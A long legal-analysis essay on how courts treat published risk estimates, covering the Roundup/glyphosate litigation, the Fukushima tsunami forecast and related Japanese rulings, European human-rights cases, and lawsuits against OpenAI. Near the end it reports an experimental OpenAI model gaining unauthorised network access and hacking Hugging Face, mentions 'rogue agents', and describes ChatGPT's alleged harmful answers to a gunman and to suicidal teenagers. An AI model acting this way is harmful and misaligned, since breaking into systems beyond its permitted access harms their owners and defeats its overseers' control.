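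In October 2017 IARC said that members had been "approached by various parties" asking them to justify positions in drafts, and that scientists should not feel pressured to discuss their deliberations. Soon afterwards Reuters compared a draft of the chapter on animal studies with the published version. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that defends agricultural biotechnology, Reuters found ten changes, each of which deleted a conclusion unfavourable to a cancer link or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not establish who had made the changes.

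IARC answered that drafts change as a group debates them and that the members had agreed on the final text. Some changes are expected when a panel meets for eight days to revise a draft, but ten in the same direction call for an explanation. IARC could not give a detailed one because of its confidentiality rule, which lets experts argue freely.

Another criticism was that the group had not considered newer results from the Agricultural Health Study, which had followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators. The study's early results showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but IARC gave them limited weight because too little time had passed for many cancers to appear. Blair knew that the newer, unpublished results also showed no link, and acknowledged under oath in 2017 that they would have made the classification less likely. IARC replied that it considers only published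 research. That rule keeps out company studies that nobody can check, but here it also excluded data that would have answered IARC's objection to the early results.

Christopher Portier drew the most personal criticism. He had attended the Lyon meeting as an invited specialist, advising the group but not voting. Later that month he signed a consulting contract with a law firm involved in glyphosate litigation. The firm had paid him about $160,000 by 2017, and he became one of the three experts whom Chhabria allowed to testify. Portier has denied that the money influenced his opinion. Because he signed the contract after the classification and had no vote, it is poor evidence that lawyers shaped IARC's decision, but it was a legitimate subject for cross-examination.

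In *Delmore-Barton v. Monsanto Company*, a federal judge found that the statistician Robert Tarone had become critical of IARC's methods on his own. The judge let Monsanto use him as a witness although the company had not retained him for the litigation.

Members of Congress challenged US funding for IARC. In 2016 Jason Chaffetz, chair of the House oversight committee, asked the National Institutes of Health to explain why it funded the agency. The following year Lamar Smith, chair of the House science committee, asked IARC's director, Christopher Wild, to provide witnesses and warned that the United States might reconsider its support. Wild defended the assessment in writing, refused to send anyone to testify, and invited committee members to Lyon instead. In January 2018 IARC published a long reply to its critics and stood by the classification.

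Monsanto also had to hand over internal documents, many of which became public from 2017. One was a plan, written before the Lyon meeting, to organise protests against the finding Monsanto expected. In a 2015 email, a company scientist suggested that Monsanto could write papers for outside academics to edit and sign, and recalled having handled a safety review published in 2000 that way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review, but the journal retracted it in November 2025. McKinnon (2026), in *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review*, attributes the retraction to ghostwriting. The EPA says that it does not rely directly on review articles and that the retraction does not affect its assessment.

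These disclosures about IARC and Monsanto give a jury very little evidence about whether glyphosate causes lymphoma. They hurt Monsanto more than IARC because punitive damages depend on the defendant's conduct, and IARC was not a defendant.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell sued Monsanto in St. Louis in 2019, blaming about 20 years of Roundup use for his non-Hodgkin lymphoma. According to the Federalist Society, the jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence. It agreed only that the company should have warned him, and awarded $1.25 million. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the award in *Durnell v. Monsanto* (2025).

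Monsanto argued preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires manufacturers to submit pesticide labels to the EPA for approval and forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether this blocked Roundup suits. The law firm Dechert notes that the Third Circuit had sided with Monsanto, and the Ninth and Eleventh with patients.

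On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Both sides accepted that a jury's finding that a label needed a warning counts as a state labelling requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning and that Monsanto had to use the approved label or face penalties. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add a warning, so it conflicted with FIFRA. Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling.

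Durnell had replied that Missouri law and FIFRA required the same thing, since FIFRA prohibits "misbranded" pesticides, including any whose label lacks a necessary warning. Kavanaugh thought this argument operated "at far too high a level of generality", because Congress had given the EPA the job of deciding which warnings each product needs.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, accepted Durnell's argument. She stressed that under FIFRA an approved label is only initial evidence that a product complies, so a registered pesticide can still be misbranded. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the container could leak, and it later penalised Monsanto for selling the product under that label. She saw no reason why approval should protect the company from a state jury applying the same standard when it had not protected the company from the EPA.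 Monsanto could have applied to change the label or stopped selling Roundup.

The majority's strongest point is that, in practice, a manufacturer cannot follow both the label approved in Washington and a different one that a jury in St. Louis would have preferred. Juries in different states might also want different warnings. The majority's answer about new evidence is less convincing. Kavanaugh pointed out that companies must report new safety information and that anyone can ask the EPA to act. But the EPA began its current review of glyphosate in 2009 and had not finished when the Court ruled 17 years later. During that time, state juries were the main bodies able to respond to IARC's classification.

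FIFRA gives legal force to the EPA's decisions about labels and none to IARC's findings, so the Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, whether IARC or the EPA had read the evidence correctly, or whether the EPA's assessment was sound. The same reasoning could apply to other products. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects manufacturers to cite the decision under federal labelling laws for food and consumer goods, several of which have wording nearly identical to FIFRA's.

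### The remaining claims and the settlement

Plaintiffs can still argue that Roundup has a defective design, that Monsanto was negligent, or that it committed fraud, provided the claim is not in effect a complaint about the label. Three women took such claims to trial in St. Louis in the autumn of 2026. Their lawyers told the jury that Monsanto had failed to test Roundup adequately, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026). Bayer pointed to the EPA's safety assessments, and on 29 October the jury unanimously found for the company. A manufacturer can therefore use the EPA's finding both to block claims about warnings and as evidence against other claims.

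Bayer has been trying for years to settle with people who are not yet ill. In 2020 it proposed that a panel of scientists decide whether Roundup causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and that the panel's finding bind future claimants. Chhabria doubted that a court could properly take the question away from juries, or bind all later cases to one answer while the science was still developing. Bayer withdrew the plan, and the following year Chhabria rejected a revised one worth about $2 billion.

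On 20 November 2026 Missouri state judge Timothy Boyer, who had also presided over Durnell's case, gave final approval to a larger settlement, under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. It covers people exposed before February 2026, whether or not they have fallen ill yet. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, how old they were at diagnosis and how severe their illness is (Lieb, 2026, *Bayer's $7.25 billion Roundup cancer settlement approved*). People diagnosed at 78 or older will get the least.

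Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed Bayer's Roundup settlement, called it the "scariest, worst future settlement that's ever been contemplated". Inquisitr's *Missouri judge approves Bayer's up to $7.25 billion Roundup settlement* (2026) reports the objection that it binds people for decades and rules out punitive damages while Roundup stays on sale. Other lawyers for patients think that after *Durnell*, patients would often get nothing without the settlement. The two sides announced the terms four months before the Supreme Court ruled, when patients still had their strongest claim to bargain with, so objectors would probably struggle to get a better offer now, though they could still appeal.

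Bayer has also taken glyphosate out of new Roundup products for home use in the United States. IARC's classification helped change what gardeners can buy, although neither California's efforts nor any jury verdict led to a cancer warning on the label.

The EPA had planned to finish its new assessment in late 2026. On 22 September it agreed to widen the review with the Department of Health and Human Services, and *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported that the assessment was now due early in 2027. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had been on Johnson's legal team before taking office. In November researchers at the NIH, which is part of Kennedy's department, released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) contrasted them sharply with the EPA's view, while *Glyphosate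 Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) objected that they contained no new data. If the EPA decides to require a cancer warning, a state claim demanding the same warning would add nothing to federal law, and under Kavanaugh's reasoning patients could then sue over Roundup sold without it, though presumably only over sales after the change.

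## Published probabilities as proof that a disaster was foreseeable

Victims of a disaster can use an official estimate to argue that somebody should have foreseen and prevented it, much as Roundup patients used IARC's classification to argue that a product had made them ill. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japanese courts disagreed for more than a decade about what one such estimate proved.

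### Twenty percent in thirty years

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, Japan set up a government headquarters to collect what seismologists knew and share it with the public. In July 2002 its Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of the seabed off north-eastern Japan, where one tectonic plate slides under another at the Japan Trench. The assessment covered "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking before a large tsunami. One of these killed about 22,000 people on the Sanriku coast in 1896.

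The committee wrote that a similar earthquake could strike anywhere along a strip beside the trench, from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo, in the south. The Supreme Court of Japan's *2021 (Ju) 342*, a 2022 judgment, reports that the committee put the chance at about 20 percent within 30 years and about 30 percent within 50. The committee estimated the earthquake's tsunami magnitude, which is based on the waves it produces, at around 8.2. For any particular 200-kilometre stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the committee put the 30-year chance at about 6 percent.

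The committee had counted three such earthquakes in the strip in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed that they happen at random at a constant average rate. On that assumption the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−3t/400)

which comes to 20 percent for 30 years. The figure therefore depended on three events, and seismologists disagreed about two of them. Some thought the 1611 earthquake had struck off Hokkaido, or that an undersea landslide had caused the tsunami. Others placed the 1677 earthquake closer to land. Without the 1611 event the formula gives 14 percent, and without either it gives 7 percent.

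Nobody had a record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, but the committee included that stretch because the plates meet in much the same way along the whole strip. Some researchers replied that a large tsunami might also need thick, soft sediment in the trench, which they found only off Sanriku.

The records of the committee's discussions, which the Tokyo High Court examined in 2025, show that members considered how their assessment would affect the public. When they debated the 1611 earthquake, the secretariat preferred to keep its location off Sanriku "as a warning". The expert leading the discussion worried that counting fewer events would make the probability too low to serve as a warning. Cabinet Office officials preferred not to publish the assessment because they doubted that it could justify heavy spending on defences. They had a sentence added to the preface saying that the figures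 contained errors because records of past earthquakes were scarce.

In March 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D. It gave this forecast an A for the size of the earthquake and a C, "slightly low", for both its location and its probability. The forecast for the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, got an A for all three. The headquarters explained that the probability grade described how reliable the number was, not how soon an earthquake might come. A C meant that the true chance might be well below or well above 20 percent.

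### From a probability to a wave height

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had built the four southern reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above sea level. In August 2002 the nuclear safety agency asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that the new assessment implied. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the agency settled for an inquiry into how the committee behind the assessment had reached its view. The engineer asked a committee member, who said that he and others had objected to that view. TEPCO then offered to treat the assessment as one possibility in a research project, and the agency accepted.

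In 2006 the agency told operators to recheck their plants against tsunamis that were possible but extremely rare. TEPCO's engineers expected the agency's reviewers to insist that they use the 2002 assessment. The company had an affiliate run many simulations with a model of the fault behind the 1896 tsunami relocated to the sea off Fukushima. In spring 2008 the affiliate reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the southern end of the site, with water about 2.6 metres deep beside the reactor 4 building. The plant's original design had allowed for 3.1 metres.

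The affiliate based this calculation only on the committee's view of where an earthquake could happen and how big it could be, so it did not need the 20 percent probability. The probability mattered next, in deciding whether to act on the result.

In June 2008 the engineers told Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, that keeping out a 15.7-metre tsunami would take a wall about 10 metres high, built on ground 10 metres above sea level. The next month Muto decided to first ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, to study the assessment. TEPCO kept the reactors running and did not report the 15.7-metre result to the government until 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, caused a tsunami that flooded almost the whole site, up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings. The flood knocked out the emergency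 power, and three reactors melted down.

### The state's liability

Residents whose homes were contaminated by the fallout sued the state for not ordering TEPCO to protect the plant, and several lower courts agreed with them. In 2017 the Fukushima District Court held that the 2002 assessment should have led both TEPCO and the government to foresee a 15.7-metre tsunami, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). In 2020 the Sendai High Court held that the industry minister could have foreseen flooding by the end of 2002 and should have acted by the end of 2006.

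On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one. The majority concluded that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the assessment, TEPCO would have built a seawall to stop the tsunami it had calculated in 2008. They considered that calculation reasonable and cautious, equivalent to the worst case anyone could then imagine. A wall designed to match it would have protected mainly the south-east side of the site, but the real tsunami was far larger and also came over the east side. The majority therefore found that the plant would probably have flooded anyway, so the state's inaction had not caused the accident. They did not decide whether the tsunami had been foreseeable.

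Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who agreed, noted that the earthquake released more than 20 times the energy the committee had expected, though he found it hard not to think that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow". Justice Koichi Kusano asked what would have happened if the earthquake had been the size the committee forecast. Going reactor by reactor, he concluded that the plant would probably have kept or soon regained outside power and avoided a meltdown without any new defences. On this view, the state's failure to act made no difference for either the forecast earthquake or the actual one. Kusano acknowledged that his reasoning relied partly on luck, because on the day of the earthquake reactor 4's fuel was in a storage pool and reactor 3 was drawing power through reactor 2.

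Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He argued that the law required the minister to guard against even extremely rare disasters, and that the assessment was a reasonable basis for doing so because the committee had prepared it carefully. He attributed the assessment's C grade to a lack of data, which is normal for rare events. A seawall would have taken years to build, so he said TEPCO should meanwhile have fitted watertight doors and seals to protect the emergency power supply. He thought these would probably have held in 2011.

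The majority replied that experts before the accident had not thought watertight buildings necessary in addition to a seawall. Miura answered that TEPCO had not published its calculation, so experts had never had to consider a plant in this position. Miura seems right, because the majority asked what careful people in the industry would have done, and the industry's practice had developed while everyone assumed that the site would stay dry.

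JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, reported that about thirty similar suits were pending at the time. *News Watch*, a bulletin from the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that lower courts have since followed the 2022 ruling.

### The criminal trial

Tokyo prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the accident. A citizens' panel overruled them, and in 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted Muto, the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata for professional negligence. The charges covered 13 people injured in explosions and 44 who died after the evacuation, many of them hospital patients.

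The court-appointed lawyers argued that TEPCO's executives should have shut the reactors down until a seawall or other works were complete. They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished the works in time. The courts held that the executives' foresight had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown, because a power company with a legal duty to supply electricity could not stop a major plant on a vague suspicion.

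The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025 (Supreme Court of Japan, *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* ["professional negligence resulting in death and injury"], 2025). The High Court had held that the assessment carried weight nobody could ignore, but did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The Supreme Court found nothing unreasonable in this view. The committee had offered no positive evidence for treating the whole strip as one zone, its parent body had given the forecast a low grade, and regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it. The acquittals became final six days later, after the court-appointed lawyers did not challenge the decision (The Japan Times, 2025).

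In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* ("Final appeal decision in the TEPCO nuclear accident criminal case"), criminal law professor Maeda (2025) considered the result natural under Japanese precedent. Under that precedent, judges weigh foresight and the duty to prevent harm together on the facts of each case.

Kusano, who was also on this bench, agreed with the acquittals but thought the lawyers might have brought a different charge. He argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result to the government promptly and failed to for more than two years and ten months. The law required each reactor to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and a reactor that did not meet the technical standards could not pass. If TEPCO had reported the result in 2008 and the minister had ordered it to meet the standards, all the reactors on the low ground might have been idle when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted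 that the minister might not have given the order. The failure to report was not in the indictment, so no court has ruled on his theory.

### The 13 trillion yen award

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors on the company's behalf. According to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, such suits are rare in Japan because claimants cannot easily force a company to hand over evidence, but the accident had made much of the evidence public.

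On 13 July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, about $94 billion. The sum covered 7.08 trillion yen of compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion of decontamination and 1.62 trillion of work on the wrecked reactors. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reported that the judges found the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading experts had compiled it. They held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if it is unlikely. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reported their conclusion that the directors could have prevented the disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously. The court found that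 a fifth director had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010, too late for new defences to have made a difference.

The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. The judges agreed with the shareholders that liability required only that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami rising above the 10-metre ground, not the one that actually came, because the plant had no defence against water above that level. But they thought that if the directors had grounds to expect such a tsunami, it would be unacceptable to keep the reactors running while defences were built. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown, even to people who cared most about electricity supply. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants supplied about 23 percent of its region's power, and replacing that power would have required fuel that cost at least ten times as much per unit of electricity.

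The judges found the assessment too weak by that standard. They cited the C grade, the cautious preface and the nuclear safety agency's failure to press TEPCO. They also noted that scientists had not objected when TEPCO told them in 2008 that it was postponing a decision, and that even the engineers who wanted defences had not felt any urgency. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the strip and 40 percent to the view that it could happen only where one had happened before.

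The judges' reading of a second survey, from 2008, is open to question. On average, eight seismologists gave 32.5 percent to the view that only the known locations were dangerous, 28.75 percent to the view that tsunami earthquakes could strike anywhere but would be weaker in the south, and 38.75 percent to the view that they could strike anywhere at full strength. The judges compared 38.75 with 32.5 and saw no great difference. But the last two views both allowed for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and together they received 67.5 percent. The weaker southern earthquakes might not have flooded the site, which helps the directors, though nobody could have known that without calculating their tsunamis as well.

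After the ruling, one of the plaintiffs said she was determined to take the case to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025).

### Which factors decided the rulings

| Judges | Was the assessment enough? | Precaution considered | Would it have worked? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court majority, 2022 | Not decided | Seawall | Probably not | State not liable |
| Justice Miura, dissenting, 2022 | Yes, by July 2003 | Seawall and watertight buildings | Probably | Would have held the state liable |
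| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Yes | Prompt tsunami defences | Very probably | 13.3 trillion yen award |
| Criminal courts, 2019–2025 | No | Shutdown | Not the deciding issue | Acquittals |
| Tokyo High Court, 2025 | No | Shutdown during the works | Not decided | Award cancelled |

The source's credibility explains little of the difference. All the judges who examined the assessment knew that leading seismologists had written it under a statutory mandate. Nuclear Engineering International reported that even the presiding judge who cancelled the award thought TEPCO should have respected it.

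USALI correctly identifies the reliability of the assessment as the main disagreement between the District Court and the High Court, but the courts also had to consider which precautions the assessment was reliable enough to justify. Doubtful evidence can justify fitting watertight doors without justifying a shutdown that cuts off a large part of a region's electricity. Once judges decided that a shutdown was the only adequate precaution, the directors were likely to win.

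The High Court had a serious reason for its choice, since a director who truly expected a tsunami could hardly tell neighbours to wait three years for a wall. But under its rule, if a danger calls for drastic action, directors may do nothing until the evidence justifies that action, even when smaller steps would reduce the danger in the meantime. The owners of the Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, had taken such steps by September 2009, building an earth bank with spoil from other works and fitting doors and shutters against water. The High Court discounted this work because the doors were not fully watertight and the owners had not thought an accident imminent. Neither point shows that TEPCO could not have done something similar, although TEPCO's own calculation pointed to a much deeper flood.

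The 2008 calculation gave a tsunami height in metres, which made the danger to the plant plain in a way the regional forecast did not. But the Supreme Court also used that height to determine what wall TEPCO would have built, and found that the wall would have been too small. If the calculation had shown only that the site could flood from any direction, the state would have found it harder to argue that compliance would have been useless.

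### Öneryıldız and Budayeva

The European Court of Human Rights has held governments responsible for deaths based on warnings expressed in words rather than probabilities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a slum had grown up beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no protection against an explosion of methane, which rotting waste gives off. The authorities argued over the report and who was responsible. In April 1993 the methane exploded, the waste slid onto the houses below, and 39 people died, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives.

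The judges held that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate danger to the residents, although nobody had given a numerical probability of an explosion. The city council had contested the expert report, but the judges did not think officials could have been unaware that rotting waste produces methane, especially as Turkey had regulations on the subject. A system for drawing off the gas could have been effective without overburdening public funds.

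Budayeva's case, over the Russian mudslides of July 2000, also depended on verbal warnings. The town of Tyrnauz had mudslides almost every year, and one in 1999 had damaged its retention dam. A state institute that monitored mountain hazards repeatedly asked officials to repair the dam or, if they could not, to set up observation posts so that residents could get out in time. The European Court of Human Rights allowed governments more latitude over natural hazards than over dangerous activities they license or run. It still ruled against Russia because the mudslides kept recurring in a known area and officials had given no reason for ignoring the requests.

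The judges rejected the residents' claims for their lost homes, however. The mudslide had been exceptionally powerful, and it was unclear how much a repaired dam would have reduced the damage. An early warning could have saved people but not buildings. The judges considered separately whether the dam would have helped and whether a warning would have, while the Japanese Supreme Court treated both kinds of precaution as one question and found that causation failed. A seawall might have been useless at Fukushima, like the dam at Tyrnauz, but a timely report or watertight rooms might still have helped, like the observation posts.

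### What a number adds to a warning

Officials did not need a percentage to know that methane from rotting waste was dangerous, or that mudslides threatened Tyrnauz, where they returned year after year. The danger off Fukushima had no local record, so a probability was much more useful as proof that experts took it seriously. TEPCO would find it harder to dismiss a 20 percent chance as purely theoretical than a phrase such as "cannot be excluded". Even the High Court conceded that 6 percent in 30 years was not a low probability.

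But a number also gives a defendant more to dispute. TEPCO's lawyers could challenge the three historical earthquakes, the assumption of a constant rate and the C grade. Estimates of the danger also varied. Six percent in 30 years is about one chance in 500 a year. Yet in a 2004 study for TEPCO, which gave the committee's view only half the weight, analysts put the annual chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 slightly below one in 100,000. A later study, which TEPCO received after the accident, put it slightly below one in 10,000. These studies counted only tsunamis that would reach a given height at the plant, while the committee had counted earthquakes. The 1995 forecast in the L'Aquila trial raised a similar problem, since near-certainty over 20 years gave little indication of the risk in one week.

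None of the Fukushima judgments set a probability below which a company or government may ignore a danger. Miura came closest, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's goal that severe damage to an existing reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. The High Court objected that the goal concerns core damage, whereas the committee's 6 percent was the probability of an earthquake, which might not flood the plant or damage a reactor. That objection is fair, but it is much weaker against the later study's figure for a 10-metre tsunami, because the High Court itself had found that the plant had no defence against water above that level.

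Judges elsewhere have also avoided fixed thresholds. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found a cricket club not liable for a ball that hit a woman in the road, because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years and the chance of hitting anyone was tiny. In 1966, in a case over an oil spill in Sydney Harbour, British judges held that a defendant could not ignore even a small risk that it could have removed at no cost. In a 1980 case on the chemical benzene, three US Supreme Court justices suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer would plainly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well find one in a thousand significant. They were deciding when a regulator may act, and they refused to set a threshold between those figures.

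The Tokyo High Court also limited its ruling to the period before the accident. It wrote that courts should now consider requiring less specific foresight from nuclear company directors, so a director who received the same estimate today could not safely rely on the 2025 judgment.

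## AI developers' own risk estimates and public safety claims

At Fukushima, the most specific warning came from inside TEPCO, which had calculated a tsunami height for its own plant. AI developers also test their own models for dangers and publish some of the results, and their executives make much broader remarks about what AI might do to the world. Lawyers suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have begun to use both the test results and the remarks.

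### How a company's figures enter a case

In American courts, a claimant can use a company's own risk figures as evidence more easily than an official report. A statement by the opposing party, or by its employee about matters within the job, does not count as hearsay, so the claimant does not have to show that it came from a trustworthy official investigation. But OpenAI generally cannot give the jury its own safety report to prove that ChatGPT is safe, and has to call witnesses whom the other side can question.

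A figure used as an admission helps to prove the fact it records, such as how often a model gave dangerous answers in a test. It can also prove notice, meaning that the company knew of a danger, or had reason to know, before the claimant was hurt. Notice matters in a negligence claim and in most claims that a company should have warned its users. A figure from October cannot prove what a company knew in April, but it gives the claimant's lawyers a good reason to ask when the company first measured the problem.

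Punitive damages usually require proof that the company knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it. The company's own risk estimate can establish that it knew, and what it did next is strong evidence of whether it disregarded the danger. A bad test result helps a company that delayed the product to fix the fault, but badly damages its defense if it released the product anyway.

### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

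OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure came to over a million people, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The second comes to about 560,000.

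These percentages describe ChatGPT's users and cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people who never use a chatbot have suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI gave no rate for comparable non-users, so the relative risk cannot be calculated. The figures are much better evidence that harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI could hardly argue that it never expected people in crisis to rely on its product. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to only one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people, it would do so to 1,200 people a week.

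OpenAI also published test results for named models. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and the table gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's own standard.

| Subject of the conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

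A lawyer would mislead a jury by saying that OpenAI's earlier model failed 73 percent of users with psychosis. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which its models were likely to fail, and stated that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Still, a person harmed by the earlier model could point to a measured failure of the same kind and to an improved version that followed soon afterwards. Federal rules bar claimants from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, but allow them to use it to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

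### The suits by Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state reserved the right to seek punitive damages. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) does not cite the October 2025 figures. Florida may not need them for its consumer-law claims, which require it to show that a slogan such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" was likely to mislead people, not how many users were at risk.

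Florida quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" to prove that OpenAI knew of the dangers. It argues that ChatGPT's design was defective partly because the company released it despite believing that it could cause human extinction. Altman made the remark months before co-founding OpenAI and seven years before ChatGPT was released. Florida can use the remark against Altman, but as evidence against the company it shows at most what its future chief executive believed. A prediction about the end of the world also gives no reason to expect that a chatbot would encourage a teenager's suicide.

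Florida has better evidence in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had explained how to operate the gun minutes earlier. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of a later model, GPT-4o, from months to one week to launch a day before a Google product, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove that, it will matter far more to punitive damages than anything Altman said in 2015.

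On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults in breach of state consumer protection laws, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). At the announcement Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's recent comment to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports the quotation but does not mention the October 2025 figures. The comment may well anger jurors, but Altman made it after the deaths that the suits describe, so it cannot show what the company knew beforehand.

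OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation over the university shooting. OpenAI denies responsibility in that case and says that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In an earlier suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments mostly concern causation and largely leave foreseeability unaddressed.

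No court has yet issued a reported decision on liability in the state suits. The nearest guide is a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida let a suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, proceed. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide brought the case. The judge treated the app as a product for the design claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

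### General and specific warnings

A warning proves that an injury was foreseeable if the warning described that kind of injury, from that kind of product, early enough for the company to act.

| Statement | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world | An executive took extreme risks seriously | A different kind of harm, long before the product existed |
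| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Notice that a model could advise on crimes | No rate of failure |
| OpenAI's user estimates, 2025 | Many vulnerable people use ChatGPT | No comparison with non-users |
| OpenAI's test results, 2025 | A measured failure of a named model | Unusually hard cases |

General warnings can help a claimant, because a company whose leaders call the technology potentially catastrophic will find it harder to explain why a week of testing was enough. But the claimant still has to connect the missing tests to the injury.

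Lawyers may soon have more specific evidence about models that act beyond their makers' control. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, over several days. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had demanded an explanation. The October suits also cover such rogue agents, according to Campbell's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (2026). If another OpenAI model broke into a hospital's network next year, the hospital could cite the July incident and the states' demand, and would have little need to cite Altman's views on extinction.

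### Laws that require risk statements or punish false ones

No law required OpenAI to publish its October 2025 figures. Newer laws require developers to disclose some of their risk assessments, but mostly those about far larger disasters.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot's part in one suicide falls outside this definition. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety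 framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

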